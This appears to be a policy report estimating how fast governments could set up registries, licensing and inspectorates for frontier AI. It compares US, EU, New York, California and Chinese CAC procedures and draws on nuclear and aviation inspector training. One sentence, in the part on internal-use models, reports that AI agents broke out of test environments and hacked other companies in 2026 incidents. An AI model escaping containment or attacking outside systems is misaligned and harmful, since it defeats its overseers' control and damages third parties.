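None of these thresholds counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Many models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer, so two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in what they can do. Governments use training compute because a company can estimate it before a run starts. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

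### The federal reporting order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. These companies had to describe their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

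| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order | 0 |
| January 29, 2024 | White House announces that Commerce has used the Defense Production Act to compel reports | 91 |
| September 11, 2024 | Commerce publishes a proposed rule for quarterly reports | 317 |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | 448 |

Commerce could send its first demands quickly because it was already using the Defense Production Act for compulsory surveys of defense suppliers, needed no new statute or rule, and had only a few companies to ask. The act generally keeps companies' answers confidential, so there is little public evidence of how complete or accurate they were. The 91 days are therefore a good measure of how fast a government can ask for compute data, but a much weaker measure of how fast it can get reliable data.

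The proposed rule would have turned these demands into a permanent duty. Every quarter, a company would have had to tell Commerce whether it had carried out a covered training run or acquired a covered cluster, or planned to in the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies. The comment period ended on October 11, 2024, but Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

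Commerce probably lost the most time before it published the proposal. If it had published it on the day the White House announced the first demands, it would have had 357 days until the inauguration, about the median time from proposal to final rule in the Yackees' government-wide data. Commerce might have finished even sooner, since the Defense Production Act exempts rules issued under it from the usual procedure and normally requires only a 30-day comment period.

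Even a final rule might not have lasted, since the new administration could have repealed it through the same short procedure. The reporting duty began quickly because it relied on the President's existing powers, but Congress would probably have had to write it into a statute to make it last.

### Europe's notification duty

The EU put its notification duty in legislation from the start. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, including notification, began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

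A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that its model will reach them. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notice to include the information showing that the model meets the condition. The company in the example would know the size of its run before starting, so its notice would probably be due before the 31 days were over, but it would not need the Commission's permission to continue.

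If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has reported, it can also designate the model as one with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable models. This brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A developer can argue in its notice that its model doesn't belong in this category. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence.

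The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, also ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out how to classify and count models (European Commission, 2025). Their six reports, including one on compute thresholds, helped inform the Commission's guidelines for developers, which came out in July 2025, only two weeks before the duty began. Under the guidelines, developers may estimate compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from chip use, with an error of up to 30%. If a developer reports 1.08 × 10^25, the actual figure could therefore be anywhere from about 0.76 × 10^25 to 1.40 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold.

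For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer that failed to notify it. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, two years after the act entered into force. These powers allow the Commission to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

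The number of models that developers have notified to the Commission is harder to establish. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces the clause). Its guidance on these duties gives no count of notifications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, so roughly that many notices might be expected. If the Commission's list were much shorter, developers might be failing to notify, but the list might also exclude older models that still have time to comply or models that are not sold in Europe.

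The number of officials who handle the notices is also unclear. When the Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but those staff would also fund research, promote the use of AI and help apply the rest of the act.

### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on January 1, 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers don't have to register, so the state had little to build beyond a channel for these reports.

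New York took longer because it created both a new office and a registry. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on December 19. She signed the negotiated final version on March 27, 2026 (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The office, DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul had announced it in January, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

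DIGIT made its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, only in September 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on September 21 that registration would start in November. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened the portal as planned on November 10, 50 days after announcing the hire. That gave large developers 52 days to register before the January 1, 2027 deadline, when the law also takes effect.

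New York took almost 11 months from the first signature to open a registry for a small number of companies. The state could rely on an established regulator while DIGIT had almost no staff of its own. It also had funding. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for carrying out the law at $10.4 million, which covers computer systems and staff.

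From January 1, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must include the same basic company details as the FRONTIER Act's statement. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The statute doesn't require the statement to include a compute figure, a list of models or the date of the next training run. But Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces a clause requiring the statement to contain "all the information required by the office." DIGIT could therefore try adding these questions to the form without a new law, though a developer might object that they go beyond what the legislature intended.

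After a notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company that doesn't file $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to register. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, The Paypers reported. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law's main duties and $3 million for each later one.

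Northmoor would not have to register, although its planned model would use twice the threshold amount of compute. New York's registration duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and Northmoor earns far less. It would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a short transparency report when it released a model, but the civil penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large developers. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork but a poor basis for licensing, since a company with rich investors can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

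### What licensing would need from a registry

A registry that only collects names can run on a web form. A licensing agency would need more, because it would have to refuse permission based on the registry's contents and might have to defend the refusal in court. It would have to check the figures developers report, get information from other sources, and record models that are never released. The estimates in this table are rough judgments that assume the agency starts all three tasks when the first filings arrive.

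| Addition | Extra time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compute figures | 6 to 12 months | Writing a counting method, getting access to training logs, hiring people who can read them |
| Cloud and chip data | 12 to 24 months | Making a rule for cloud companies and data centers |
| Models used only inside a company | 3 to 6 months | Changing the form and waiting for the first quarterly filings |

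Verification matters most near a threshold, where a small error or a convenient assumption can free a developer from a legal duty. The agency would need legal access to the developer's training logs and records of chip use so it could compare them with the developer's estimate. The European experts spent about ten months on their reports, so a new agency might need most of a year to develop its own method, or less if it adopted the EU's. New York's new test center at Binghamton University has more than 80 scientists to draw on, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Public disclosures won't be enough to confirm how much compute a developer used.

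Checking filings won't reveal a developer that never files. To find one, the agency needs reports from the companies that own the computers. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive detailed, anonymized reports on how customers use them, so the auditors can spot a large job without a matching notice. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

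Both methods have gaps. Heavy chip use may come from training a new model or just from serving many customers. A developer could also split its training among data centers run by different companies, so that no single operator would see the whole run. Chip makers' sales records would help the agency identify which companies have enough chips to train a frontier model. The agency would have few sellers to ask, because Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain.

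The federal record suggests that a list of large clusters would be ready much sooner than regular reports on their use. The 2023 order set a 90-day deadline for the rules on both clusters and models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large AI training jobs, but it had not finished the rule a year later, when the administration changed. The estimate of 12 to 24 months allows for some drafting and a typical wait after the proposal. It doesn't include time for new hardware, so any check that existing chips can't perform would take longer.

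Models used only inside a company are the easiest of the three to add, if the law covers them. The EU's duties generally apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, and New York requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model to others. A company could use a powerful model for its own research for months without doing either. Such use can be dangerous, since several of the 2026 incidents that Spangler mentions involved AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

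New York and California require large developers to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's financial regulator wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 will be due by April 30. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous model before its release. But the statute doesn't require a list of every model in training or internal use. A licensing agency would need that list to tell whether anyone was operating without permission.

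Confidential filings also need a secure computer system, but the agency may not have to build one. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could share safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Belfield expected frontier regulation to focus on only 5 to 10 companies. With so few, an agency could ask each one for access to its training logs and check the compute totals by hand before the cloud rule was ready. This would cover every developer willing to cooperate, but the agency would still need data from cloud companies and chip makers to find the others.

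## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filing system

The American and European registries mostly depend on developers to register on their own initiative. In China, a company that does not register has trouble reaching customers because officials can have its app removed from app stores. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, started its register in 2022 for the algorithms that choose what people see online. Eighteen months later, it was deciding which chatbots could be released to the public.

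### Three sets of rules in two years

The CAC published its first draft, on recommendation algorithms, on August 27, 2021, and took comments until September 26, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). It later added rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated media, and then rules on generative AI services. The dates of issue and effect below come from *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a study of the Chinese and British registers.

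| Rules | Issued | In force | First public result | Days from in force to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 31, 2021 | March 1, 2022 | List published August 12, 2022 | 164 |
| Deep synthesis | December 11, 2022 | January 10, 2023 | List published June 20, 2023 | 161 |
| Generative AI services | July 10, 2023 | August 15, 2023 | First chatbots open to everyone, around the end of August 2023 | About 16 |

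The last interval is not really comparable with the other two, which end on the day the CAC published a list. The first list had 30 algorithms, according to AFP's *Alibaba, ByteDance share algorithm details with Chinese regulator* (2022), and they belonged to products already in use. The second had 41, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*. The CAC did not start publishing a national list for generative AI until April 2024, but companies could open their chatbots as soon as it approved them. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024) describes the filing and government approval that came before the opening of Baidu's Ernie Bot, one of the first.

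Sixteen days is too short to do a review from scratch, so the CAC almost certainly did most of the work before the measures took effect. The first approvals came less than five months after the draft measures, which came out on April 11, 2023, and two years after the first draft rules on algorithms. Two years is the fairer estimate for a government that has no register yet.

### What an applicant does

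Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a chatbot. The rules apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means anything open to the public. The procedure varies between provinces and has changed often, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The company files its algorithm online. It identifies the business and the employee responsible for the algorithm, describes the product, and completes a security self-assessment on a CAC template for that type of algorithm.
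2. It then starts a second filing for the model itself. This adds a fuller self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its workers followed when labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model with those questions and submits the results.
4. It gives the provincial CAC office test accounts, so that officials can question the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
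5. The provincial office forwards the application to the national CAC for final approval. The company gets a filing number, which it has to display in its product.

The account of live testing comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Some lawyers said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies. The lawyers also disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or mostly forward documents.

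The written tests come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A company needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The assessor, who may work for the company, draws samples from each set. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 900 of 1,000 general questions. It must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. This last limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

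A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model faces a much easier process. It registers the app with the regulator's local office, which relies on the model's existing approval.

### Why a filing works as permission

On paper, the system began as a duty to notify the government. The 2022 rules required companies to file within ten working days after they started providing a service, so the wording did not make them wait before launching. The generative AI measures refer to the same procedure.

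Scholars disagree about how strict the process is in practice. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Matt Sheehan wrote that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Bit Wise found evidence for both views because there are two filings, and lawyers described the algorithm filing as largely a formality but the model filing as a real review.

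A model can't open to the public until officials approve it, so the model filing is in effect a license. Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system "pre-market approval" and report that some app stores now require a filing number to list an app. In 2026 the CAC ran a campaign against AI abuses, including models that had skipped filing. Its officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents by the end of the first phase, and Huawei added a filing check to its app store, according to etnet's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. That total covers several kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many services had failed to file.

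The system lacks a clear form of refusal. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, and the CAC publishes only successful filings. A company can therefore wait indefinitely without receiving a decision it could challenge.

Apple waited at least 13 months for the CAC to register its AI service. It had already submitted AI products with Alibaba by June 2025, when iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the applications were stuck. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reported that the CAC registered the service in July 2026. The Financial Times linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States, so better testing would not have shortened it.

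### A test standard that followed the approvals

TC260 issued its technical document in February 2024, about six months after the CAC approved the first chatbots. A national standard based on it followed in April 2025 and took effect that November, more than two years after the first approvals. Pi and colleagues describe the national standard as the benchmark companies now have to meet in practice, although the in-person part of the review still has no explicit legal basis.

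The CAC could start reviewing models without a written test because it already had a related procedure. Since 2018 it had required security assessments for new internet technologies that could influence public opinion, and in the summer of 2023 some lawyers called the new model review "security assessment 2.0". Officials had also supervised online content for years, so they knew what to look for.

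This sequence saved at least six months, but the first applicants had no published standard to meet. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. The US Atomic Energy Commission also judged its first reactors case by case. Today, an American agency that refused a license on unwritten criteria would probably lose in court.

### Counts and waiting times

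The latest official count runs through October 31, 2026, and appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20. By then, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, and local offices had registered 955 apps and functions that use an approved model.

The pace of approvals has risen steadily. The CAC approved 446 services in 2025, or about 37 a month, bringing the total to 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It approved another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month.

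The older algorithm registry is much larger. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations in November 2025, of which about 87% concerned generative AI. The count is a poor guide to the number of models. Baidu filed Ernie twice, once as a consumer service and once as technology for businesses, and Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register. DeepSeek had only two entries, though it had released several major models by then. A licensing agency that wanted to make a new decision on each frontier model would need a different kind of record.

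Waiting times are less certain because the CAC doesn't publish them. In 2024, a Beijing lawyer estimated that the algorithm filing took about two months (Feng, *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms from the likes of Baidu, Alibaba*). The other estimates here come from Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial website, and are only a rough guide.

| Procedure | Final decision | Reported wait |
|---|---|---|
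| Algorithm filing | National CAC | 2 to 5 months, sometimes more |
| Model filing | National CAC, after provincial review | 3 to 6 months |
| Registration of an app that uses an approved model | Provincial CAC | 2 to 3 months |

If model filings do take 3 to 6 months, approvals at 50 a month mean that 150 to 300 eventually successful applications are under review at any time. That is a heavy load for officials who are supposed to test each model. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full review for riskier models. Pi and colleagues, who could not observe the reviews, also doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

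### Why it was fast

The CAC issued all three sets of rules without a new statute, using powers it already had. They are departmental rules, which rank below national laws but still bind companies. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law only in October 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, two years after the CAC began approving chatbots.

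The regulator also already existed, with an office in every province. It opened its filing website in 2022 and has reused it for each new set of rules, including the 2025 rules on labeling AI-generated content. The November 2026 notice includes the first service approved for human-like interaction, four months after the rules on such services took effect.

The CAC finalized its generative AI measures three months after releasing the draft for public comment, compared with a median of about a year for American rules. Companies' comments may still have had some effect, because the final measures were noticeably more lenient than the draft. Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's rule, so no company could have the measures suspended while it challenged them.

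Companies carry out most of the process themselves. They write the test questions, run the tests, compile the keyword lists and assess their own risks, while app stores check the filing numbers. This lets a small number of officials process many applications, but unless the officials' own tests are good, they depend on the applicant's evidence.

An American agency could quite easily copy the website, the templates and the division of labor. It could also copy the separate procedure for apps built on approved models, which would keep thousands of small companies out of the licensing queue. Congress would have to write the legal shortcuts into the statute, and even that would not rule out every constitutional challenge.

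### Content control and dangerous capabilities

Optimists about licensing can point out that China went from a draft on recommendation algorithms to a working veto over chatbots in two years, while the technology was changing quickly and the industry kept growing. The veto gives officials access to models before release, and Bit Wise suggests that such a system could become a stronger tool against future frontier risks. The CAC has extended its requirements several times without building a new system, so it could plausibly add tests of whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

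Skeptics can answer that the CAC was quick because it was checking something it already understood. Bit Wise's sources all expected the officials' tests to center on content, and the 31 listed risks include discrimination, psychological harm and "violating core socialist values", according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. An official can judge a chatbot's answer about politics by reading it. Testing whether a model can break into a hospital's servers requires building a realistic network, giving the model tools and working hard to bring out its full ability.

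The passing marks are also better suited to moderating content than to preventing catastrophes. A chatbot can pass with unacceptable answers to 100 questions in 1,000, and officials can order the company to block more keywords later. That error rate would be too high for questions about how to make a pathogen.

The filing also comes too late for some of the dangers a frontier license is meant to prevent, because a Chinese company can train a model and use it internally without the approval required for public release. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, found that existing registries gave governments too little information about the capabilities, computing power and security of frontier models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China's rules cover a model's outputs more fully than any other country's but do not cover AI agents at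 all. Officials removed some agents in the 2026 campaign, but removing agents is very different from testing what they can do before anyone runs them.

A training license would also be harder to enforce. The CAC can rely on app stores because a public chatbot needs customers, but a developer can train a model without going through an app store. Enforcement would depend on reports from data centers and chip makers, which American and European regulators still mostly lack.

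The Chinese government also loosened restrictions from 2022 to early 2025 to help the economy, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Some of the growth in approvals may therefore reflect more lenient review rather than more efficient review, and the published counts don't distinguish between the two.

The optimists have the stronger case on administration. Based on China's record, it is reasonable to allow about six months after a law takes effect for an established regulator to open a register and publish its first entries. The skeptics have the stronger case on testing, since the record doesn't show how long it would take to develop a trustworthy test of dangerous capabilities. The CAC's approvals did not depend on one.

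## Training and qualifying inspectors

China could review chatbots with officials who already supervised online content. Inspecting frontier AI would be less familiar work. An inspector would visit a developer, compare its records with what its computers did, question its engineers, and reach findings that hold up when the company's lawyers challenge them. No government has staff trained to do all of that. Older inspectorates usually give recruits one to three years to learn the work, although most let them handle small tasks much sooner.

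### Qualification in four inspectorates

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all qualify inspectors through courses, supervised practice and some form of final sign-off. The NRC handles US nuclear licensing; the FAA inspects airlines, pilots and aircraft makers; the IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons; and the FDA inspects drug plants.

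| Inspectorate | Courses and study | Supervised practice | Final sign-off | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, reactors | Self-study and technical courses | Small parts of inspections at first, then whole ones | Oral board of at least three people, about two hours | Up to 24 months |
| FAA, aviation safety | About 616 hours in the first year | Watching each task, then performing it | Manager checks the training record and issues a credential | 12 to 24 months |
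| IAEA, nuclear safeguards | Introductory course for each intake | Early inspections with experienced colleagues | IAEA appoints the inspector, and the host country accepts them | Months to a first inspection |
| FDA, drug plants | Courses on inspection and drug manufacturing | Inspections with an experienced investigator | Senior investigator audits the recruit's work | 2 to 3 years for foreign plants |

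The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives a recruit 24 months to qualify. The recruit first spends several months studying regulations, reactor technology and the inspector's role. Basic certification then allows limited inspection work under close supervision. After more courses and practice, the recruit appears before a board, whose members describe situations that could arise at a plant and ask what the recruit would do. The NRC tells board members not to spend the time on technical trivia. A recruit with weak areas can train further and appear again.

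The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) reports that earlier investigations had found that inspectors of nuclear material accounting could need more than two years to qualify, and that the NRC had no plan for training them faster in an emergency. In one region, inspectors had examined spent fuel storage without the proper qualification. Of 148 employees the auditors checked in jobs that required a qualification, 41 were still in training, and managers couldn't find records for another 7. The auditors chose the jobs for their importance to safety, so the sample doesn't represent the whole agency. Still, a new AI regulator should expect that, similarly, some of the inspectors it employs won't yet be qualified to work alone.

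The FAA's training is more intensive at the start. GAO's *Aviation Safety* reports that new inspectors of airlines and general aviation spend about 448 hours in classrooms and 168 hours on web courses during their first year, or roughly 15 full-time weeks. For each task, such as inspecting an aircraft cabin, they learn the basics, watch another inspector do it, and then do it themselves. An official told GAO that the goal was for inspectors to work independently by the end of the first year. In a job notice, however, the FAA warns that training may take up to 24 months, whatever the recruit's grade. In a notice for a trainee post, it adds that the recruit will work "without authority for actions or decisions" during that time.

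The FAA tends to hire experienced people from industry, so the year or two of training follows a career as a pilot or mechanic. An engineer who has trained frontier models would probably also need many months to learn how to collect evidence, apply a rule and write up a violation.

New IAEA inspectors start in groups, with an introductory course that runs every year, and make their first visits after some months of training. In one vacancy notice, the agency told applicants that the next intake would begin in February or March 2025, so anyone hired just after that might have had a long wait. To help build its supply of candidates, the IAEA has also run a traineeship since 1983, now ten months long, for young graduates and junior professionals, mainly from countries with little or no nuclear industry.

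The FDA told congressional auditors in 2019 that new staff could need two to three years of experience before inspecting drug plants abroad. An investigator abroad has little backup and may not return to the plant for years, so a missed problem can stay hidden that long.

### What a frontier AI inspector would check

A licensing agency would want to know four things when it visited Northmoor:

| Subject | A question for the inspector | People who already do similar work | What they would have to learn |
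|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Could one employee copy the weights without anyone noticing? | Penetration testers and security auditors | How large AI computing clusters work |
| Training records | Do the logs and chip use match the compute that Northmoor reported? | Machine learning engineers and forensic accountants | How to spot false or missing logs |
| Test results | Did Northmoor test the model it plans to release, and did the tests bring out its full ability? | Researchers at government institutes and private test groups | How to turn a research result into a legal finding |
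| Internal use | Which models run inside the company, and what systems can they change? | Bank examiners and teams that look for insider threats | How to follow thousands of AI agents at once |

Security is the easiest of these subjects to staff, because companies already pay outsiders to try to break into their networks. Test results are probably the hardest. Only a few hundred people in the world may have built serious tests of dangerous capabilities (this is a guess), and the AI companies employ many of them.

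No inspector needs to be an expert in all four subjects. The NRC has separate qualifications for inspectors in fire protection, cybersecurity, radiation protection and more than a dozen other specialties. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026) divides the agency's inspectors among six specialties. An AI agency could send a team with one specialist in each subject, led by someone who knows how to run an inspection.

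The inspectorate could be small. Suppose the agency oversees ten developers, visits each twice a year and sends four inspectors for three weeks each time. With these invented numbers, it needs 10 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 240 inspector-weeks a year, or 12 inspectors if each can spend 20 weeks a year on site. Finding 12 good ones could still be slow. The FAA missed its staffing targets for inspectors by 4 to 6% from 2017 to 2019, partly because airlines wanted the same people. It began making job offers on the spot and paying higher starting salaries in the specialties it could not fill.

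Conflict-of-interest rules would further reduce the number of candidates. The FAA limits its inspectors' investments in aviation companies. An AI agency with the same rule would have to ask many of its best candidates to give up shares in AI developers, and those shares could be worth more than they would earn in an entire government career. Inspectors who handled model weights or tests related to biological weapons would probably also need security clearances, which can add months to hiring.

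### Which parts can be shortened

Classroom time is the easiest part of training to cut. In June 2025 the NRC introduced a new path for resident inspectors, who work full-time at a reactor site. According to the NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025), the first phase should take a few weeks and the basic phase several months. Recruits then become apprentices at a plant, where they handle routine tasks alone and learn the harder ones from a senior inspector. The NRC (2025) requires only a short list of formal courses on this path. Recruits advance when they can do the work to the required standard, and finish with a practical assessment in a simulated setting. The path is too new to show how much time it saves.

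Agencies can also give credit for what a recruit already knows. At the NRC, managers can accept past experience in place of a training requirement, and a recruit can take an exam instead of a course. In 2021 the NRC described a "partial qualification" that would let certain reactor inspectors learn to inspect spent fuel storage without completing a second full program. A penetration tester who joined an AI agency could likewise skip the security courses and start with the courses on evidence and procedure.

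The final sign-off takes only hours, so dropping it would save almost no time. It is also the only point at which anyone other than the recruit's supervisor decides whether the recruit is ready.

Supervised practice is much harder to shorten, especially in a small industry. The agency in the example makes 20 visits a year. If each visit has room for two trainees, and a trainee must attend five visits before qualifying, the agency can qualify eight people a year. Qualifying all 12 of its inspectors would take 18 months, even if it hired them all on the first day. The FAA doesn't have this problem because it oversees more than 7,000 air operators, so its trainees can find something to inspect every week.

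Mock inspections would help. A national laboratory that runs its own large computers could let trainees search its logs for an unreported training run hidden by the instructors. Trainees could repeat the exercise several times in a month, and the instructors would know what each trainee had missed, which they could never be sure of at a real company. But practicing at a willing laboratory would prepare trainees poorly for a company that delays, withholds documents or disputes every question.

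The first group of inspectors would also have nobody qualified to supervise them. The NRC lets technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors support an inspection if a fully qualified inspector guides them, and the same rule would suit a new AI agency well. The agency could borrow lead inspectors from nuclear or bank regulation and pair them with AI engineers. The lead inspectors would know how to get answers from reluctant companies, and the engineers could judge whether those answers made sense. These teams could probably make limited visits three to six months after hiring, though the engineers might need 12 to 18 months before they could lead visits themselves. Both figures are rough estimates based on the nuclear and aviation programs.

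An AI agency must also certify its first inspectors before there are any certified AI inspectors to sit on the board. The NRC lets some license reviewers qualify on previous experience, after a manager reviews their knowledge and a director approves. An AI agency would have little choice but to do the same for its first inspectors. It should record the reasons in each case, because a company that loses its license may well ask in court how the inspector qualified.

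Training also depends on the rules. FAA training offices generally wait until a regulation is final before deciding whether it needs a new course, because a draft can change. That makes sense for an agency with thousands of working inspectors, but a new AI agency should start teaching inspectors while its rules are still in draft, beginning with skills they will need whatever the final rules are, such as reading training logs and interviewing engineers.

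Experience with one technology doesn't fully prepare an inspector for the next. GAO describes FAA inspectors who could not properly certify farming operations that used drones because they didn't know how existing requirements applied to drones. The FAA fixed this by updating a course. AI inspectors would need such updates far more often, so the AI agency should plan for continuing training from the start.

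### Inspectors trained before the law took effect

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to keep inspector training from delaying inspections. Countries began signing the treaty in January 1993, and a preparatory commission started work in The Hague the next month to build the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary was the 65th, on October 31, 1996, which set the date at April 29, 1997. The commission recruited and trained inspectors before that date, and inspections began within weeks of it.

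This took more than four years from the first signatures, but it was far faster than the chemical plant program at DHS when counted from the day the treaty took effect. DHS made its first site visits at least three years after its statute. The treaty's inspections could start sooner because the countries had paid for the preparation and given the commission authority to hire before the treaty bound anyone.

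The commission also had advantages that an AI agency would lack. It could recruit chemists and munitions specialists from armies and the chemical industry. The treaty listed the chemicals that countries had to declare and described the inspections in a long annex, so instructors knew what to teach. Much of the early work was checking declared stocks and sites against what was there. AI inspectors may find that a developer has changed its model several times since declaring it, a problem that inspectors of chemical shells did not have.

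Early hiring can be wasteful. The Chemical Weapons Convention could have taken effect as early as January 1995, and inspectors ready by then would have waited 27 months for their first inspection. If an AI law stalled for that long, many engineers would leave for better-paid work, and those who stayed would have learned on models that were by then two generations old. Voluntary reviews of new models could at least keep government engineers' skills current.

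The United States began missile inspections even faster. It created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out a missile treaty signed with the Soviet Union the month before, and the agency's teams began inspecting Soviet sites that July. The agency drew heavily on military officers and linguists, and its inspectors mostly had to identify and count missiles. A reader raised this example in a comment on a plan for slowing AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The reader argued that the treaty followed decades of negotiation between governments that understood the weapons well, and that nothing similar exists for AI.

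The nearest precedent within AI is the UK AI Security Institute. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, started in June, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which took its present name in 2025. The institute had begun testing models by early February 2024 and published results for five unnamed models that May.

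The institute ran its first tests about three months after its formal launch, and a little over nine months after the taskforce was announced. Nine months is the better guide for a country without an existing team, but it covers only one part of an inspector's job. The institute tested models that companies had agreed to share, and it did not need to prove that a company's training records were truthful or defend a licence refusal in court.

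### Private auditors

A government short of inspectors can ask private auditors to do part of the work. The FAA has long authorized private people and companies to examine pilots or approve aircraft parts on its behalf. At the end of 2025 it had 8,452 of these "designees", more than the 7,477 people in its own safety organization.

The FAA needs qualified staff to supervise the manufacturers' employees who approve work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the agency to oversee those employees more closely, and the FAA recently set out a clearer process for cases in which a company interferes with them. An AI agency that delegated everything on its first day would have nobody to notice such interference. Shepardson reported for Reuters in February 2026 that a federal watchdog had found the FAA's oversight of United Airlines insufficient, and that the agency had sometimes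 inspected virtually because it lacked inspectors.

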